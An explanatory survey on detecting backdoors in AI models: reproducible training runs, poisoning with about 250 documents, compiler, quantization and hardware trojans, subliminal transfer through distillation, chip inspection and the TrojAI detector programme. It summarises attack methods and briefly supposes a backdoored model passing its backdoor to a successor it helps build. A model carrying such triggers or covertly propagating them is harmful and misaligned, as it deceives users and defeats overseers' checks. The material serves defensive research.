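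Gensyn, a company building a market for computing power on machines whose owners don't know each other, has since trained a model on a cluster in a way that outsiders can check bit for bit. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It appears to be the largest published run that can be checked this way. Gensyn wrote a library, RepOps, that performs every sum in the same order on every device instead of logging rounding decisions. RepOps also removes several smaller differences between chips. For example, Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps makes all other chips do the same.

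Gensyn published the data, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on a single GPU, or on an ordinary CPU, and compare its hash with the published one. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would take almost two and a half years to repeat the whole run, so they propose that many volunteers each check a small part.

This exactness made training about five times slower than with standard software on the same cluster. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, and it averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo scored 31.9. The slowdown may soon shrink. *CertiSum* (2026) describes training that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and on clusters arranged in different ways, and is often faster than training in the usual 16-bit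 format. It uses very low-precision numbers, whose products have so few digits that a 32-bit total can often hold their sum exactly. Without rounding, the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

Exact sums would also help guard against a backdoor in the library used for replay. Everyone who audits OPEN-1B uses RepOps, which is proprietary. If it contained a backdoor, every replay would reproduce the tampered weights and every hash would match. Reproducible builds have the same weakness when everyone uses the same compiler. To get the protection of DDC, someone would have to write a second library independently, which is difficult if it must copy thousands of arbitrary choices about order and rounding. If the sums are exact, any correct library should give the same answer.

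### Proving the training cryptographically

All these audits require someone outside the company to have the training data, which many companies refuse to share. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove that requirement. Such a proof is a file that shows a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. The developer would publish a hash of the data, then prove that a stated training procedure, applied to data with that hash, produced the model. The training procedure would have to be public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes, and many companies regard that as a trade secret too.

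Such proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. Kaizen, a 2024 system, seems to be the largest published example of proving a neural network's actual training steps. It handled a simplified image classifier with about 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues, who compared Kaizen with their own system, put the time to prove one step on 16 images at 22 minutes. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, put it at about 15 minutes. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B took would require 2.3 years, for a network with less than a hundredth of the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the last.

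Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a language model with current techniques. In their method, the developer instead commits to a set of weights by publishing a value that fits only those weights. An auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on it. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This prevents a developer from submitting one model for testing and releasing another. It doesn't help much against a hidden trigger, because a model with a backdoor will get a normal score on any text without the trigger.

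### What a successful audit shows

An exact audit is good at exposing documents that a developer used but left out of the published data. Suppose a developer scattered 250 of them at random through a run like OPEN-1B's. Each one would change the hash of the step that used it. Auditors who replayed a random 1 per cent of the run would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the replay would take about nine days on a single H100.

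But the audit passes if the same 250 documents are in the published data. The developer may not know about them if an outsider planted them by data poisoning.

The number 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. To test this, the researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on 20 tokens per weight, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

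The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the increase in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 raised perplexity by over 200 in models of every size, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

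Smaller experiments gave similar results for other payloads. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. In another, they trained a finished chat model further to obey harmful requests followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

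These payloads are simple, and the researchers don't know whether more complicated ones need more documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. So the result shows that a small number of documents can plant a backdoor at this stage, but not that 250 web pages are enough to compromise a finished product.

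The experiment is still a problem for approximate audits, because the hidden code that Choi and colleagues detected came to about 25 million tokens, whereas 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000. Donaghy and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to insist on exact replay.

After an exact replay, the auditor still has to check the training data. When a compiler passes DDC, people can review its source code, which is laborious but possible. OPEN-1B's data consists of 332 million documents. Someone who spent a minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost 2,800 years to read them. Even that wouldn't settle whether the model has a hidden trigger. A line of source code specifies what a compiler will do, whereas a document's effect on a model depends on all the other documents and on their order in training.

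A program could read the training data, but someone would have to specify what to look for. Random gibberish after an odd phrase might stand out, but an attacker can choose a less conspicuous payload. Souly and colleagues also mention work by Wassim Bouaziz and others in which a model learned a response to a particular prompt although neither appeared in its training data, so searching the data for the trigger would find nothing. If the program is a language model, someone has to check it for backdoors too.

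### Provenance and inspection

*ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by researchers at Cambridge, argues that a trustworthy model requires assured provenance for "the whole chain", including the software tools, the data and the order of the data. Donaghy and colleagues are more optimistic about what a complete record can do, writing that an exact audit doesn't remove a model's biases but lets an auditor be certain which ones may be present. That seems too strong, since an auditor can know exactly what data a model was trained on without knowing what it learned.

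Bullwinkel and colleagues ask instead what a user can learn from the model's files alone. Training is so expensive that people share and reuse models, and most people who download one get no training record they could replay. Even an honest developer with a perfect record may have included poisoned data by accident. Inspecting the weights could reveal a backdoor in either case, whoever planted it, though a failed search wouldn't rule one out.

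Provenance therefore can't replace inspection while nobody can read the data, but it can make inspection easier. Choi and colleagues argue that auditors who know what a model trained on can aim their tests better. The developer might not have to hand over the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to hidden training data and later answers auditors' questions about it with proofs. For instance, if an inspector found a suspicious phrase in a model, the developer could prove how many training documents contained it.

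## Tampering that reaches a model through its tools or its parent model

Thompson's compiler inserted its backdoor during compilation, after people had read the source code. Similarly, after someone has inspected a trained model's file, other software rearranges the model's calculations, often rounds its weights to save memory, and sends the work to a chip. An attacker who controls one of these steps can change what the model does without altering the inspected file.

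Thompson's compiler also passed its backdoor on to every compiler built with it. Similarly, developers train new models on the output of older ones, and the new models can pick up some of the older models' behaviour. Experiments suggest that tampered tools are about as dangerous for models as for ordinary programs, but that inheritance between models is weaker and less predictable than the self-copying of Thompson's backdoor.

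### Backdoors in a model's structure

A model's file often contains a description of its operations as well as the weights. It might specify multiplying the input by one block of weights and then setting negative results to zero. Engineers call this description the computational graph, and an attacker can put a trigger and payload there instead of in the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues gave an image classifier new random weights and retrained it on clean data. Afterwards, a backdoor in the graph still worked on 96.2 per cent of triggered images, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked on less than 2 per cent. Repeating the training run wouldn't expose a backdoor in the graph, because the auditor would use the same graph.

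The graph is far shorter than the list of weights, so people can review it much as they review source code. But only 37 per cent of the professional reviewers in Langford's study noticed the added part. Over six months, Protect AI's automatic scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Some of these issues were graphs that look like architectural backdoors, though Childress and colleagues point out that nobody has publicly shown a trigger that works on any of them.

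### Machine-learning compilers

A machine-learning compiler translates the graph into fast machine code for a particular chip, partly by merging operations. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 becomes 0.1x + 0.2.

The two formulas are mathematically equal, but rounding can make their last digits differ, as it does in training. When the researchers tested three widely used compilers on two kinds of hardware, the compiled models' outputs always differed from the originals, but by less than a millionth. The classifiers gave the same answer before and after compilation on all 100 test images.

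A malicious compiler can go further and add a backdoor to a model while compiling it. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by altering TVM, one of the most popular machine-learning compilers. The backdoor worked on every triggered input and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. The training data, weights and original graph were all clean, so inspecting them would have revealed nothing. The image trigger had 300 bits, far too many to search. The text trigger had only about 22 bits, or 4.8 million possibilities. At a million queries a second, a tester could try them all in five seconds, but only if they knew what form the trigger took. The sequence doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary text is unlikely to set it off.

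ImpNet is like the part of Thompson's attack that changed the login program, but it doesn't copy the backdoor into later compilers. A machine-learning compiler is an ordinary program, so DDC and reproducible builds could help show that its executable matches its source. Clifford and colleagues think a person would still have to read that source line by line to find the added rule, because it contains none of the errors that automatic tools look for. Inspecting the compiled model is also difficult. In one language model they examined, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a function that already had 12,000.

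An attack can also work through an unmodified compiler. Chen and colleagues built image classifiers whose backdoor didn't work until an official, unaltered compiler processed them. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance and four backdoor detectors found nothing. Afterwards, the trigger worked essentially every time, while the models gave almost exactly the same answers to clean images as before. The attack exploits tiny rounding differences that vary between compilers and chips, so the researchers could target a single combination. One backdoor worked on 99.8 per cent of triggered images with a certain compiler on a GPU, but did no better than chance with the same compiler on a CPU. DDC wouldn't help here because the compiler matches its source and the source contains nothing malicious.

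The same researchers looked for natural trojans, trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. In 31 of them, they found patterns that reliably changed the model's answer after compilation. This is less alarming than it sounds because they had searched for images on which a model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could swap them, and because the patterns they found were fairly large.

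### Rounding the weights

People who run a language model on their own computer usually use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to one of them. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different models therefore have the same quantized copy, and a model that behaves well at full precision can have the same quantized copy as one that doesn't.

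In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can exploit quantization in GGUF, a family of formats used by the popular programs ollama and llama.cpp. They produced versions of three language models that seemed harmless at full precision, but quantizing them raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points in one test and the rate of planted content by 85 points in another. The attack worked for nine GGUF formats, although these use more complicated rounding than the formats earlier attacks targeted.

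*AGENTQ* (2026) describes a similar attack on an agent, a language model that can operate other programs. When asked an ordinary question about investment returns, the version quantized to 4 bits called the attacker's chosen tool in all 10 runs, and the 16-bit version never did. The researchers had also trained the model to respond to a trigger phrase, but adding it to the question didn't change either result, so quantization alone triggered the tool call.

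*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that testing only the original model misses backdoors that quantization activates. Further training can also activate a backdoor. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an attack that stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the model. In the *AGENTQ* case, testing the quantized copy would have been enough, because the payload appeared in response to an ordinary question. If an attacker made the payload require a secret phrase as well, testers would again have to find one input among a vast number.

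### Tampered chips

An accelerator is a chip that performs a network's multiplications and additions quickly. A hardware trojan in the chip can alter a model as it runs. *Evil from Within* (2023) demonstrated this on a commercial accelerator with a model that recognises traffic signs. The trojan replaced 30 of the model's weights, or 0.069 per cent, as the chip processed them, so the model's file stayed unchanged. The trojan made the circuit only 0.24 per cent larger and didn't slow it down.

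An attack called HAMLOCK splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. The model reacts faintly to the trigger, with almost no effect on its answers, and the chip supplies the payload. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the simplest version misclassified every triggered image on the tampered chip. Without the tampered chip, the model misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of them. Two backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with the model, as one would expect, because they look for an input that changes the answer and this model had none. The extra circuitry took up about 0.1 per cent of the chip at most.

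These experiments used image classifiers. Swarup Bhunia, who worked on HAMLOCK, told Help Net Security that he expects the method to carry over to language models and that his group is working on it. *HAMLOCK* (2025) calls for defences that cover hardware and software together.

### Checking the system that people use

Checking a model's weights file is not enough to clear the deployed system. Inspectors also need to examine the quantized and compiled model, running on the kind of chip that users will have. A company that offers the same model in three formats, each on two kinds of chip, has six systems to check.

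An obvious test is to give the model the same inputs before and after each step and compare the outputs. This catches changes that affect many inputs, including the one in *AGENTQ*. It doesn't catch a secret trigger, because the tester is very unlikely to include it in the inputs. The outputs also won't match exactly, so the tester has to ignore small differences, which Chen's attack exploits.

Comparing outputs on real queries would be more useful, because an attacker has to send the trigger at some point. An operator could repeat a random sample of queries on a second system with a different compiler and chip. If the operator rechecks 1 per cent of queries and the attacker sends the trigger 100 times, the chance of catching at least one is 63 per cent. The exact arithmetic that Donaghy and colleagues used for training would make this check more precise, since two systems that haven't been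 tampered with would then produce exactly the same outputs. But the attacker may need to use the trigger only once, and a backdoor in the weights would affect both systems equally.

Clifford and colleagues considered running every input twice, once with a little random noise added to disrupt any trigger. This doubles the computation, and they expect attackers could design triggers that survive the noise. Formal verification, which would prove mathematically that the compiler preserves what a program does, is not ready for this problem. According to Chen and colleagues, current tools for machine-learning compilers check for logical errors and cover only some transformations, but rounding differences usually aren't errors.

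Digital signatures and attestation protect files on their way to the user. A signature can reveal a swapped model file, as Apple's signature did with XcodeGhost. With attestation, a machine's hardware signs a report of the software it has loaded, which could include the model. Neither shows that the original file was clean, and a report signed by a tampered chip does little to protect against that tampering. Clifford and colleagues conclude that users of safety-critical models should refuse precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they can't verify. For chips, Bhunia recommends examining the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

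### Training on another model's output

Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, because the small one is cheaper to run. This is known as distillation. In its simplest form, the teacher writes answers to a set of prompts and the student trains on them like any other text. Another form also uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. At every position in the text, the training program tries to reduce

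D = Σᵥ p_T(v) log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) ),

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. D is zero when the two models agree exactly.

A teacher model's output probabilities contain much more information than its text. Suppose a teacher gives "yes" a probability of 97 per cent and "sorry" 3 per cent, where a clean model would give "sorry" almost nothing. A student that trains on the probabilities encounters this difference every time, but one that trains on the text rarely does, because the written answer is nearly always "yes".

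In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell the teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies containing anything but numbers and separators, fine-tune the student on the rest and ask it to name its favourite animal. In Nief and colleagues' version, training on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher told to love wolves raised the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves from 8.9 to as much as 50.4 per cent.

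Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, the trained model from which a developer makes more specialised versions. For example, an owl preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also gave a mathematical explanation, which is easy to follow in a simplified case. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and θ + Δ the teacher's weights after a small change gives it the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

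s = ηJᵀJΔ, so that Δ · s = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The last expression is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. This holds whether the input is about cats or is a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, Δ has no particular meaning for it and the argument fails. Even with the same starting weights, the argument gives only the direction of the step, not how much of the trait the student will acquire.

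Later experiments found weaker transfer between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many teacher-student pairs of small Pythia language models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, 19 per cent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students were trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and a Llama student in a few per cent. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that hidden preferences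 pass more readily between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering, and that an attacker can make them depend on a password.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a side effect of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. With no such instructions in the test, the wolf-trained student's figure fell from 50.4 per cent to 12.9. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they trained all 160 million weights of a model. LoRA is therefore not strictly necessary, but an attacker could hardly rely on an effect that depends so much on the student's training settings.

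### Whether a trigger passes on

A constant preference can influence everything a teacher writes, but a backdoor is meant to have no influence until its trigger appears, so a student has much less to learn from. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six models with standard backdoors, using clean prompts and the teachers' probabilities. The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10 to 93 per cent, but every student's was below 6 per cent. The researchers warn against relying on this, since students' attack success rates reached about 60 per cent when the backdoors were designed to survive distillation.

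*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared training students on their teachers' text with training them on their teachers' probabilities. The teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger. Students trained on the text refused 1.7 per cent of such requests on average, slightly less than models with no distillation. Students trained on the probabilities refused 20 per cent on average and 85.5 per cent in the strongest case, although none of their training prompts was a backdoor example. The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, but no student reproduced it, so a scanner searching for that sentence would have missed every inherited backdoor.

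These students trained on only 3,000 examples, which may be why the text seemed safe. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used far more. They trained teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise, then had them write number sequences. The teachers answered in French on 95.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name. Students from the same base model, trained on the teachers' probabilities for 90,000 sequences, did so on 23.5 per cent, and never when the prompt had a man's name or no name. Their training data contained no names or French. The students also answered in French on 20.2 per cent of prompts with women's names that the teachers hadn't trained on. Training students on only the written numbers took 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17 per cent.

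A backdoor's trigger can change as it passes from a teacher model to its student. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a certain rare two-letter string. They distilled each teacher into a smaller student on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. To see how precise the trigger was, they also tested six other two-letter strings that should have had no effect.

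| Model family and position of the string | Teacher refuses: trigger | Teacher refuses: other strings | Student refuses: trigger | Student refuses: other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 96% | 51% | 16% | 19% |
| Gemma, random position | 100% | 14% | 79% | 26% |
| Llama, end of request | 100% | 71% | 97% | 6% |

The Qwen student mostly failed to learn the backdoor. The Gemma student learned a broader trigger than its teacher's, and the Llama student a much narrower one. In another test, Gemma teachers responded to the string anywhere in a request, while students trained with it only at the end responded to it only there. Llama and Gemma models learned the version with the string at the end almost as well from the 150 poisoned examples alone as they did with a teacher. Because a trigger can change or fail to transfer, an auditor shouldn't assume that the parent's trigger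 will work on the child. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing the string in several positions.

### Compilers and model lineages

Thompson's compiler copied its rules exactly, so the backdoor would have worked as well in the hundredth generation as in the first. Distillation has no mechanism for exact copying, and in the French experiment the students' rate was about a quarter of the teachers'. If each further generation kept a quarter, the rate would fall to about 6 per cent in the next and 1.4 per cent in the one after. These figures are only an illustration, because the experiment stopped at one generation and an attacker might design a backdoor that lasts longer. Fine-tuning a downloaded model is closer to Thompson's case, because the developer starts with an exact copy of its weights, including any backdoor.

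Part of the remedy is to take training data from a model of another family, just as DDC relies on an unrelated second compiler. This avoids most of the subliminal transfer found so far through numbers, but the results with ordinary text show that it isn't guaranteed to work. Reading the data wouldn't help much, because a list of numbers from a tampered teacher looks like any other.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Yona draws a more general lesson from Thompson's lecture. Thompson warned people not to trust code they hadn't entirely created themselves. Yona argues that a network's weights are in effect code, since they carry out some procedure, and that training gives developers very little control over that procedure, so the warning applies even to a model they trained from scratch. Anyone able to change the weights could also add a backdoor to an otherwise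 safe model. Yona concludes that security requires mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what procedure a network's weights carry out.

DDC is a counterexample to the general form of this argument, because a tester can use it without understanding any machine code. But the tester needs a second, independent way to produce the same file. For a model's weights, the only way is to repeat the original training exactly, so Yona's conclusion is more convincing for models than for compilers.

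Yona adds that a tampered compiler could corrupt the tools a defender uses to examine it. Yona doesn't expect advanced AI to hide its own weights in this way in the foreseeable future, but thinks the possibility deserves attention. A closer parallel would be a backdoored language model that helps write its successor's training code or check the successor for backdoors. Such a model could in principle recognise the task and respond by passing on its backdoor, as Thompson's compiler did. Unlike Thompson's compiler, it would have to leave its changes in code or data that people can read.

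## Comparing chips and models with clean references

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) gives a tester a clean copy of the compiler to compare with the suspect one. A chip's owner can't build a second copy, and someone who downloads a model can rarely repeat its training. But they may be able to get chips or models of the same kind that they know are clean, and check whether theirs resembles them. This is much easier than the mechanistic interpretability that Yona calls for, because it doesn't require understanding the circuit or the weights.

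Comparing chips or models with clean references is also less exact than DDC. Clean copies of a compiler built the same way are identical, so even one differing byte needs an explanation. Clean chips differ slightly, and clean models from separate training runs can differ a lot. An inspector has to learn how much clean copies vary and can detect only tampering that stands out from this variation.

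### Power use as a fingerprint

The part of a hardware trojan that waits for the trigger must monitor the chip's signals, so it uses a little power even if the trigger never arrives. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal et al., 2007) proposed looking for such traces. The idea came from code-breaking, where attackers work out a chip's secret key from its power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Engineers call these side channels because they reveal information the chip was never meant to output.

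The tester runs the same inputs on a few clean chips from a batch and records their power use as they run. A statistical model of how these recordings vary serves as the batch's fingerprint. The tester then runs the same inputs on the remaining chips and treats any chip whose recording falls outside the normal range as suspect.

Suppose clean chips use 100 milliwatts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 milliwatts because a factory can't make every transistor exactly alike. If the tester flags chips below 94 or above 106, the test raises a false alarm on about 3 clean chips in 1,000. A trojan that uses 10 milliwatts raises the average to 110, and the test catches 98 per cent of the chips that contain it. A trojan that uses 0.1 milliwatts raises the average to 100.1, and the test flags about 3 in 1,000 of those chips, the same as for clean ones. Measuring each chip many times doesn't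 help, because it averages out errors in the instrument but not the real differences between clean chips.

Comparing the power use of different parts of the same chip can reveal some of these small trojans. Manufacturing variation tends to raise or lower power use across a whole chip in similar proportion, whereas a trojan adds power only where its own gates are. Suppose one part of the chip uses 60 of the 100 milliwatts, another uses 40, and the tester can measure them separately. The ratio is then about 1.5 on every clean chip, whether the chip uses more power than average or less. If the second part contains the 0.1-milliwatt trojan, the ratio falls to 1.496, which is easy to detect if clean chips rarely differ from 1.5 by more than 0.001. A trojan a tenth that size would change the ratio too little to distinguish from normal variation.

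Agrawal and colleagues used signal processing that exploits such patterns to detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. Their power measurements were simulated, not taken from manufactured chips, and they warned that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how engineers design them. This limit is serious because a circuit that recognises one 64-bit value needs roughly 500 transistors, which is one part in 200,000 of a chip with 100 million.

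### Where the clean chips come from

Testers must establish that the chips used to make the fingerprint are clean. They usually do this by taking the chips apart layer by layer and comparing them with the design, which destroys the chips. They therefore measure a few chips, dismantle those to check them, and rely on the fingerprint for the rest. If the factory added a trojan to every chip, dismantling a few should reveal it. If it tampered with only some and the dismantled chips happen to be clean, testers can still detect the others by their power use, provided the trojan is large enough.

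Some researchers replace the clean chips with a simulation of the design, but the simulation must then predict manufacturing variation accurately. Others compare different regions of the same chip, much as in the ratio example. Neither approach reveals a trojan in the design itself.

### Comparing photographs of a chip with its design

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested how well trojans can be found by taking a chip apart and comparing it with its design files. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, each with smaller components than the last. The researchers already had the chips and couldn't add trojans to them, so one team secretly altered the design files instead. A second team then had to find every place where chip and file differed. Puschner and colleagues point out that this kind of comparison assumes the original design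 is free of trojans.

Designers assemble chips from a library of standard cells, small blocks that each perform one logical operation, and put filler cells, which do nothing, in the gaps. For each chip, one team made ten changes at random positions. Four imitated an attacker who adds a logic cell where the design has only filler, and six imitated one who replaces a logic cell with a different one. A second team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and matched the pictures to the design file. A program looked for connections where there should have been only filler, and compared each logic cell with another cell that had the same label in the file.

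| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dirt caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. The researchers thought a clean room, a better microscope and better software might have caught the three changes they missed.

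Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to test whether image quality was the problem. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove dirt and noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright spots. Their method found all 24 replaced cells. It raised fewer false alarms than the original method on the 90 nm and 28 nm chips, and slightly more on the 40 nm chip. It raised over 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where bright flecks resembled vias.

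They also compared every pair of cells that have the same width but different functions. In the 28 nm library, five such pairs had identical patterns of vias. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one pair each, and the 65 nm library had several that were nearly identical. In most of these pairs, the cells perform opposite operations. For example, one passes a signal on unchanged and the other inverts it. An attacker who swapped these cells could change what a chip does without visibly changing the pictures, and Dorschel and colleagues worked out a design in which such swaps disabled a processor's access checks. The earlier results therefore overstated how well the comparison works against a deliberate attacker, because Puschner's team had chosen its replacements at random. Designers can address this by leaving the lookalike cells out of sensitive chips, with almost no effect on size or speed.

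Photographs can provide much stronger evidence than power measurements that a chip has no trojan. They cover every cell in the examined area, including those in a trigger that never activates, and the inspector doesn't need to guess what the trigger might be. If no two cells in the library look alike, a match with the reference rules out any swapped or added cell. Ordinary photographs don't show subtler changes, such as altered chemical treatment of the silicon. The inspection also destroys the chip, and photographing each one took between 23 and 53 hours, so testers still rely on sampling and fingerprints for the chips people will use.

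### A testing ground for detectors of poisoned models

The largest attempt to do something similar for models was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in February 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) reports its final results. The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and can't see how the seller trained it. It also funded work on reconstructing and removing triggers. Reconstruction did better than weight analysis on large models.

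The evaluators, led by the US standards institute NIST, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They included image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion weights. The evaluators released the models in rounds, each devoted to one kind of task. In a typical round, research teams received a set of models labelled clean or backdoored and used it to develop a detector, a program that takes a model and returns the probability that it has a backdoor. They sent the detector to NIST, which ran it on a secret set of models on a machine cut off from the internet and returned the scores. This stopped researchers from studying the test models by hand. NIST also held back a third set to see whether teams were fitting their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

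If the poisoned models in such a test are also worse at their ordinary task, a detector can score well by recognising badly trained models rather than backdoors. The evaluators set a minimum accuracy for the models they released and tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has adjusted to fool a clean model. Ordinary mistakes by clean models still caused false alarms throughout the programme.

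The scoring also changed. At first, NIST used a measure that heavily penalised confident wrong answers, and teams learned to improve their scores by avoiding extreme probabilities. NIST then switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half:

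ROC-AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀),

where s₁ is the detector's score for the poisoned model and s₀ its score for the clean one.

A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still miss many backdoors. Suppose the scores of clean and poisoned models follow two bell curves of equal width, and the user accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of clean models. A detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.98 will catch about 90 per cent of poisoned models, one with 0.90 will catch 57 per cent, and one with 0.67 only 15 per cent. When backdoors are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct detections. Among 1,000 models of which 10 have backdoors, the best of these detectors would flag 9 poisoned models and about 50 clean ones.

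### Judging a model from its weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the statistics of a model's weights, without running the model. An obvious way to start would be to compare each weight with the one in the same position in a clean model. For chips this works, because every chip made from a layout has the same cell in the same place. In a neural network, the position of a neuron within its layer has no meaning. Take a tiny network with two neurons,

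f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁x) + v₂ max(0, w₂x).

Exchanging w₁ with w₂ and v₁ with v₂ gives the same function, because only the order of the two terms changes. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, all equivalent if the neighbouring layers are rearranged to match. Training runs that start from different random weights end up with different orders, and an attacker can shuffle the neurons without affecting the backdoor. A detector that depends on the order could flag a harmless shuffle as tampering, or miss a backdoor it would have caught in another position.

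SRI International, one of the TrojAI teams, built a detector that ignores the order of a model's neurons. For each layer, it makes a histogram by counting how many weights fall into each of 100 ranges. Shuffling the neurons doesn't change these counts. The detector also makes a histogram of the layer's singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions and aren't changed by shuffling either. A small neural network, trained on labelled clean and poisoned models, then predicts from all the histograms whether the model has a backdoor.

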